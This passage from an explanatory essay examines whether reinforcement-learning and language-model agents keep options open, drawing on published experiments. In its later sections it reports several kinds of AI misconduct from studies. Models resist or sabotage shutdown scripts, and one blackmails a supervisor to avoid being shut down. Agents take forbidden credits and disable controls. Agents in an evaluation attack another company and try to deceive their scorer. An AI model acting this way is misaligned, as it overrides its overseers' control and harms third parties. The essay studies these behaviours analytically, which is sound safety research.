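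Matthews and colleagues studied a more extreme form of sharing, called LEO. Its network takes only the current state as input and estimates the value of every action for every goal. The program then looks up the estimates for the chosen goal. The network can therefore learn about all goals from each step. With 512 goals in the survival game Craftax, LEO made training only 34 per cent slower than learning about one goal at a time, while relabelling each step with every goal was 264 times slower than LEO.

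LEO made progress on many hard goals but often did worse than standard methods on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues think this is because the network has to divide its computation among all 512 goals, even though the agent pursues only one at a time. To correct this, they trained a second network that receives the goal as an input, as standard methods do, and learns from both LEO and its own experience. For example, LEO learned early to collect coal, though not very reliably, and the second network learned from LEO's successes and went on to do much better. The combined system kept LEO's gains on hard goals without its losses on easy ones.

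Serving every goal at once can therefore make a network less accurate without giving it a default behaviour. LEO has separate estimates for each goal, and its objective does not pull them towards an average. If its estimates for the coal are poor, it may take a wrong action, but there is no reason to expect that action to keep more outcomes reachable. Training also did not reward the agents for preparing for other goals, because it treated each success as the end of an episode, even though the agent then received a new goal and continued from where it was.

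### Defaults from ordinary training

As the LIBERO tests showed, robots may ignore their instructions when the scene already identifies the task. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on how much a robot's actions can reveal about its instruction L beyond what its camera image V does:

I(L; A | V) ≤ H(L | V)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If each scene always comes with the same task, this uncertainty is zero, so ordinary training can produce a shared default without any penalty on goal information. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) makes a similar argument, noting that a drawer in the image usually means the instruction is to open or close it.

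Lian and colleagues tested how far a robot could get without instructions by removing them from training altogether. They used four sets of LIBERO tasks:

| LIBERO tasks | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three sets, each scene has one task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene, and the robot without instructions did about as well as if it had picked a task at random. These results show that a robot could ignore its instructions and still do well in many scenes, but not that normally trained robots ignore them.

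Tests of normally trained robots give mixed results. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a model moved in clearly different directions when given opposite instructions, but mostly stopped doing so when the researchers replaced the image with another of the same scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react strongly to empty instructions and to words about direction, but much less to rephrasing or to mentions of objects that aren't there. Their defaults are therefore only partly independent of the goal.

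To make robots rely more on their instructions, Lian and colleagues rewarded actions that carried information about those instructions, the reverse of InfoBot's penalty. On four tasks in an unfamiliar simulator, the success rate rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. These opposite incentives both helped agents in new environments, probably because Goyal and colleagues' mazes required much the same behaviour whatever the goal was, while the robots' training data gave them too little reason to learn what their instructions meant.

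An agent can also keep a default from before it learned its current tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Although they rewarded only success and did not penalise departures from the original model, reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to that model and left its performance on other tasks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting.

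Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to the source of the training examples. Reinforcement learning draws them from the model's own behaviour, so it mostly strengthens what the model already does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to this kind of data rather than to an explicit penalty.

In this case the default is the original model, not an average over the current goals. If that model already tended to keep options open, the tendency might survive further training. But Shenfeld and colleagues' result is about which solution training finds when several work equally well. It gives no reason to expect an agent to keep a habit that lowers its reward, which is the case where option-preserving behaviour is hardest to explain.

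### Common defaults and option-rich defaults

The default is an average over what the agent does for each goal, so it depends on how often each goal comes up and not on how many outcomes a place keeps reachable. The altered hub example shows this clearly. One prize has its own door and the other three are behind the hub, where a sign makes the final choice free. With β at 0.3, the formula gives:

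| Share of episodes with a goal behind the hub | Default chance of going to the hub | Chance when the goal is the prize with the door | Chance when the goal is behind the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 10% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.7% | Below 0.1% | 7% |

In the first row, an agent told to fetch the prize that has its own door still goes to the hub one time in ten, even though its prize isn't there. With a default that favoured neither route, it would do so only 3 per cent of the time. These extra visits don't depend on the hub offering several prizes, since every number in the first row would be the same if the hub led to just one prize that was the goal in 75 per cent of episodes. An observer might still mistake them for option-keeping, because the agent gives up reward and ends up with three prizes within reach.

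In the second row, the hub leads to as many prizes as before, but the default is now to take the door. An agent told to fetch a prize behind the hub usually takes the door anyway and gets nothing.

The default behaviour can even be one that removes every option. Suppose the original hub has no sign, and the agent can also take the one-way door to the consolation prize of 0.4. If β is above about 0.74, the agent should take that door whatever its goal is.

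Penalties on using other kinds of information can cause detours too. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) penalises an agent for using information about its state, such as its exact position. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar penalty. Under such a penalty, an agent may prefer a longer route that is simpler to follow. If that route passes through a place with many exits, the agent may seem to value the exits when it only prefers the route because it requires fewer decisions.

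An experimenter could separate these explanations by training agents with the same goals and goal frequencies but different numbers of prize locations behind the hub. For example, the three goals behind the hub could share one location for one agent and have separate locations for another. The delay, the total chance of a goal behind the hub and the ease of choosing once there would have to be the same for both agents. If the agents had only learned a common default, they should go to the hub equally often when told to fetch the prize with its own door. Going more often when the hub led to three locations would be evidence that the number of options mattered.

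## Do language-model agents keep options open when following instructions?

A language model first learns to predict human text, so it has default behaviours before anyone gives it a task. Developers then train it to follow instructions and reward it for completing many kinds of task, such as solving maths problems or fixing software. An agent built on such a model receives its goal as an instruction and has tools for working with files, websites or other programs.

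Language models learn from human text, which often describes people saving money, keeping spare keys and trying to stay alive. Unlike an XLand agent, a language model could therefore reproduce option-preserving behaviour that no reward taught it. Instructions also specify less than XLand goals do. For example, "Move the website to the new server" leaves open whether the agent may delete the old copy, and what it should do if someone tries to switch it off halfway through.

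Keeping options open may also cost these agents less. The XLand agents' training discounted every later reward, so a detour reduced their return. Many language models instead learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each result. In its simplest form, the training maximises

J(π) = E [ f(y, y*) ]

where y is the model's response, y* is the correct result and f is the program's score. This formula contains no penalty for extra steps. An agent that copied a spare password on its way to the right result would lose nothing, so training of this kind would not remove the habit.

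When a language-model agent keeps its options open, it may be imitating text, pursuing its stated task, misreading an ambiguous instruction, or showing a general tendency learned in training. Only the last would be a new reason to expect an agent that knows its goal to keep its options open.

### From useful behaviour to goal

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain how such a tendency might arise. They consider a future model trained on a large body of data and then with human feedback on many computer tasks. They mainly assume that, other things being equal, a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal is correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until the model pursues them for their own sake. They compare this with people, who evolved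 to want social approval because it was correlated with having more descendants.

Ngo and colleagues also expect some goals to extend beyond the training tasks. For example, developers trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, mainly on English instructions, but it also followed French ones. A goal of acquiring resources might similarly carry over to tasks that don't need them. They present this as a conjecture that researchers can't yet state formally, and acknowledge that a model may learn several goals, some of which limit others.

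The altered hub example, with one prize behind its own door and three behind the hub, shows a difficulty with this argument. If all four goals are equally common, going to the hub coincides with success in three quarters of episodes, but following the instruction coincides with success in all of them. Training should therefore favour following the instruction. The argument is stronger if nearly every training task goes through the hub, because "go to the hub, then do as instructed" then earns almost as much reward as "do as instructed". It is also stronger if unnecessary visits to the hub don't reduce reward, because an agent could then learn to collect resources on every task.

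*What goals will AIs have* compares this possibility with its rivals. It lists six hypotheses about the goals of a hypothetical AI system from around 2027 that has had a great deal of reinforcement learning on varied tasks. Three of the paper's authors estimated how likely each hypothesis was to be a prominent part of the truth. Their estimates add up to more than 100 per cent because several hypotheses could be partly right. The middle column of the table shows what each hypothesis would imply for an option that the current task doesn't need.

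| What the system pursues | Would it give up reward for an unneeded option? | Authors' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Written specifications and instructions | Only if they ask for it | 25%, 5%, 40% |
| What its developers intended | Only if they would want it | 15%, 30%, 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Depends on the distortion | 70%, 40%, 50% |
| Reward, or whatever training would reward | No | 50%, 5%, 20% |
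| Things that went together with reward, such as resources | Yes, if the option provides them | 50%, 80%, 50% |
| Something else, such as a character from its training text | If that character would | 50%, 90%, 50% |

Ngo and colleagues' argument about resources belongs in the fifth row. *What goals will AIs have* objects that many things besides goals such as knowledge or power might go together with reward. A system trained on thousands of video games might instead learn to make any visible score go up, a goal that would not generally lead it to keep its options open.

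The authors also gave a probability of 80 to 90 per cent that a system would pursue different goals in different circumstances. Such a system might obey any explicit instruction and follow a general preference for resources or survival only when its instructions didn't cover the situation. This preference would be hard to detect, because clarifying the instruction would make the behaviour disappear, just as if ambiguity had caused it.

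### Written scenarios

InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 76 scenarios in which a model is given a situation and asked what it would do. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its developers' aims for strategic reasons, and deception. In one, the model manages a project that is behind schedule and must report to a boss who might replace the model.

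In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think through its later training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A second language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the behaviour the scenario was designed to test.

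| Stage of training | Share of responses showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The share was lower at the end of training than at the start. It should have risen if reinforcement learning on many tasks taught a general preference for survival and resources. Between the first and last stages, the behaviour disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in 3. The behaviour also became less common in a larger model from the same family, falling from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

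The early rise that Alparslan and colleagues describe during reinforcement learning may be partly noise. The peak at step 200 is a single measurement, and the five earlier measurements from this stage were between 34 and 41 per cent, close to the value before reinforcement learning began. Most of the rise came from training on comparisons. That would fit an earlier result that Ngo and colleagues cite, in which larger models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals.

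However, these results are only weak evidence against Ngo and colleagues' argument. Getting a maths answer right gives a model little reason to acquire resources, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, so acquiring them would not have correlated with reward. A fair test would use training tasks that often require money, access or computing power.

The measurements also have problems. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, some responses may have been cut off before they got to what the model would do. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's responses but only 55 per cent of those at step 200, so the height of the peak depends heavily on which judge is used.

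Imitation is a serious possibility in any test of this kind. One scenario asks the model how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. A model that proposes secret steps may just be continuing the story it was given. Alparslan and colleagues labelled the scenarios for harmful wording, worthy causes and people who stood in the model's way. Together these features explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and they found no sign that harmful wording caused the overall decline. But they didn't test whether the models would act as they had written. Several of the behaviours, such as deception, also don't necessarily keep options open.

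### Shutdown in the middle of a task

An agent that resists shutdown may be trying to keep its options open, since it can do almost nothing once switched off. But it may also care only about its current task and need to stay on until it has finished, just as the delivery robot needs to charge its battery.

Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models on a series of maths problems. Partway through, the agent learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. All three models have since been superseded.

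An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they counted an agent as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so shut itself down:

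| What the agent knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Only that the next request would cause a shutdown | 7% |
| Also, from the start, that it must comply | 84% |
| Also that complying came before everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| Also that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown came after the task | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 episodes. In the first row, much of what counted as non-compliance was mild. The agent often tried to submit its answers early or save its work before shutdown. In the second row, the agent sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. Whenever the agent failed to comply, it mentioned in its reasoning the need to finish the task or avoid losing progress.

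The last row best separates option-keeping from pursuit of the stated task, because staying on no longer helps with the task once the agent has submitted its answers. Staying on would still keep thousands of other outcomes within reach, so an agent that valued options for their own sake should have tried to do so at least occasionally. Gemini never tried in 1,000 episodes, so its true rate of trying in this setting is probably below about 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 episodes each.

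This doesn't rule out a preference for staying on that any clear request would override. The agent in the last row was explicitly told to shut down, so staying on would have meant disobeying. A stricter test would let the agent choose between two equally acceptable ways of finishing, only one of which leaves it running.

Ambiguity explains much of the change from row to row, though people disagree about how ambiguous the instructions were. A commenter on the study asked whether someone who had agreed to let their pen be taken during a quiz would try to hide it. The researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because the maths was trivially easy and a sudden shutdown warning looked like part of the puzzle. The model's reasoning gives this some support. Among the episodes in which the model didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of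 the real challenge in 33 per cent of those without advance notice and 89 per cent of those with it.

The position of an instruction matters as well as its wording. Developers usually put standing rules in a system prompt, which is meant to outrank the user's messages. Yet *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that Schlatter and colleagues' models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it moved from the user's message to the system prompt. Perhaps the models gave more weight to the message that contained their task. A strong drive to survive would not obviously depend on where the instruction appeared.

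Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks this is weak evidence that future systems would do so when the result would be catastrophic. The maths experiment was one study of one task and involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear instruction came from Grok 4. He adds that an agent may have several goals, such as finishing its task and respecting people's wishes, so showing that survival helps with the task doesn't show that the agent will choose survival overall.

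Other commenters on Google DeepMind's study disagreed about why the behaviour matters. One called it "narrow" instrumental convergence, meaning the agent stays on because its current task requires it, not because training gave it a general wish to survive. Another replied that the narrow kind was worrying enough, since an agent could work out afresh in every session that staying on helps with whatever task it has. This is the convergence argument, which doesn't require the agent to prefer keeping options open. The difference matters in practice because an agent that stays on only to complete its task has no reason to resist shutdown once the task is over.

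In another experiment Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. One commenter thought this research showed models resisting shutdown even without a specific goal, which would be evidence that pursuing a stated task does not fully explain the resistance. But the scenario also resembles a thriller, and a model trained on fiction might have been imitating such stories.

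In a study by University of California researchers, reported by Fortune (2026), some models also acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggest that this behaviour may come from patterns in human data, since people try to save loved ones and even strangers. Protecting another model doesn't directly keep any of an agent's own options open, so option value is a poor explanation unless the agent expects the other model's help. Imitation is a better explanation, though the researchers also consider a general aversion to harming other agents.

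### Shortcuts in ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid ambiguous instructions and scenarios that read like fiction. They gave agents seven ordinary computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, the shortcut was to disable the controls that would end a training run, keep a machine running after its scheduled end, or leave hidden notes for future sessions.

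The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of every job, 1,680 runs in all. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions differed in one condition at a time. The table shows six of them, with 210 runs each. The counts in the middle four rows are calculated from the differences in rates that the researchers report.

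| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs with shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Open | 4 |
| Forbidden, and success is critical | Open | 4 |
| Covered only by a vague rule | Open | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | Open | 17 |
| Permitted but useless for the task | Open | 1 |
| Forbidden | Blocked | 37 |

Comparing the two permitted versions gives direct evidence on whether agents keep options open, because an agent that wanted credits, access or running time for their own sake should have taken some even when they didn't help with the job. Agents did so in only one of 210 runs. This counts against option-keeping only if the unhelpful shortcuts still provided something an agent could use later, which may not have been true of every job.

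Pursuit of the stated task explains the rest of the table well. Agents took the forbidden shortcut most often when they couldn't finish the job without it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also examined the records of the 86 runs and found that the shortcut served the task in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after scaling down its service, and took exactly that amount from another team. An agent building up resources in case it needed them later would have had a reason to take more. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the job unfinished.

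The vague rule added ten cases, but most agents that took the shortcut weren't confused about what was allowed. In 69 of the 83 runs, they had first opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models and blocked procedures, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report that the job was blocked reduced this to 4.

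Three of the seven jobs produced 73 of the 86 cases. The other four, including the one with hidden notes, produced 13. Of these shortcuts, leaving notes for a future session is the closest to keeping options open for an unknown next task. It was rare, which is evidence against a strong general tendency to keep options open. However, each agent worked on a single short job and might behave differently if it knew that its sessions would continue.

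The agents seem less likely to have been imitating stories here than in the blackmail experiment, because they found their dilemmas in log files and policy documents. They clearly mentioned that they might be in a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, though a model could suspect this without writing it down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that their low rate can't be compared directly with rates from other tests, which count different things. *The Law of Stop* cites another benchmark of harmless, realistic scenarios, where shutdown resistance was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at roughly 16 per cent.

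### How much control do agents gain?

Each of these tests looks for particular behaviours, such as renaming a shutdown script. A measure of empowerment might catch option-keeping that nobody thought to look for. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate it from records of what an agent read and did. They use the quantity

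E_s [ I(A; S′ | S = s) ]

where A is the agent's action in state s and S′ is the state it reaches some random number of steps later. A trained network estimates this mutual information from text, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as one state.

Salge and colleagues define empowerment as the most influence an agent could have. Song and colleagues instead measure the influence it actually exerts under its current policy. In the original hub example, the agent that keeps its options open scores lower on this measure than the one that goes straight to its prize. The direct agent knows its goal and takes each of the four doors in a quarter of episodes, so an observer who doesn't know the goal learns 2 bits about where the agent will end up from seeing which door it takes. The agent that always goes to the hub reveals nothing by its first move and 2 bits by its choice of prize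 there, for an average of 1 bit per move.

The measure should therefore rise with competence, and Song and colleagues mostly found that it did. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, agents that exerted more influence generally earned more reward on three of the four kinds of site. There was no clear relationship on the shopping site, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

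High empowerment scores sometimes reflected mistakes. On a simulated version of Reddit, a discussion site, the Qwen model did badly at its tasks but had fairly high empowerment because it left the simulation for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. Neither behaviour looks like deliberate option-keeping, since an agent can reach many different states without keeping useful ones available.

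Song and colleagues also studied gaining access by removing the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hiding the username and password on another page. GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the model typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error.

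This shows that the measure can flag a moment when an agent gains control, which could help people monitor the agent. But the agent had to log in to do its tasks, just as an agent has to walk through the hub when there is no other route to the prize, so the result doesn't show that it sought control for its own sake. An experimenter could test for that by giving GPT-4o tasks it can finish without logging in and checking whether it still looks for the password.

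### An attack to understand the scorer

Experiments like these give agents only small opportunities. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

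The agents seem to have wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decided whether they had succeeded. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company's summary of the report, gives this as the reconstructed motive. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a post that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating.

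On this account, the agents were gathering information. Like the XLand agent that had to look at its cubes, agents that don't know how a scorer works can raise their score on the current task by finding out. Breaking into another company's systems also put more outcomes within their reach, but the ramp did the same for the XLand agent, so this alone isn't evidence of option-keeping. An effort to keep access that didn't help the agents understand or deceive the scorer would be evidence.

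The test with the delivery robot's floor plan would apply here too. In a sealed environment, researchers could give some agents a full description of the scorer and withhold it from others. If only the uninformed agents tried to break into other systems, they were probably looking for that information. If the informed agents also tried, they might want access for other reasons, such as changing their scores.

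The stated task explains only part of this behaviour, because an agent that followed the purpose of the evaluation would not have tried to cheat. Ambiguity might explain some confusion about which systems the agents could attack, but it doesn't explain well why they spent days trying to deceive a scorer. The agents may have been imitating hackers they had read about, since the evaluation asked them to hack. A general tendency may well have been involved too, but it looks more like pursuing a high score than preferring to keep options open. That would fit the reward hypothesis in *What goals will AIs have*.

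The incident has no comparison group, and the agents' own records are uncertain evidence of their motives. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If researchers found such runs, they could check whether the agents had earned reward for learning about scorers, gaining access to other systems, or both.
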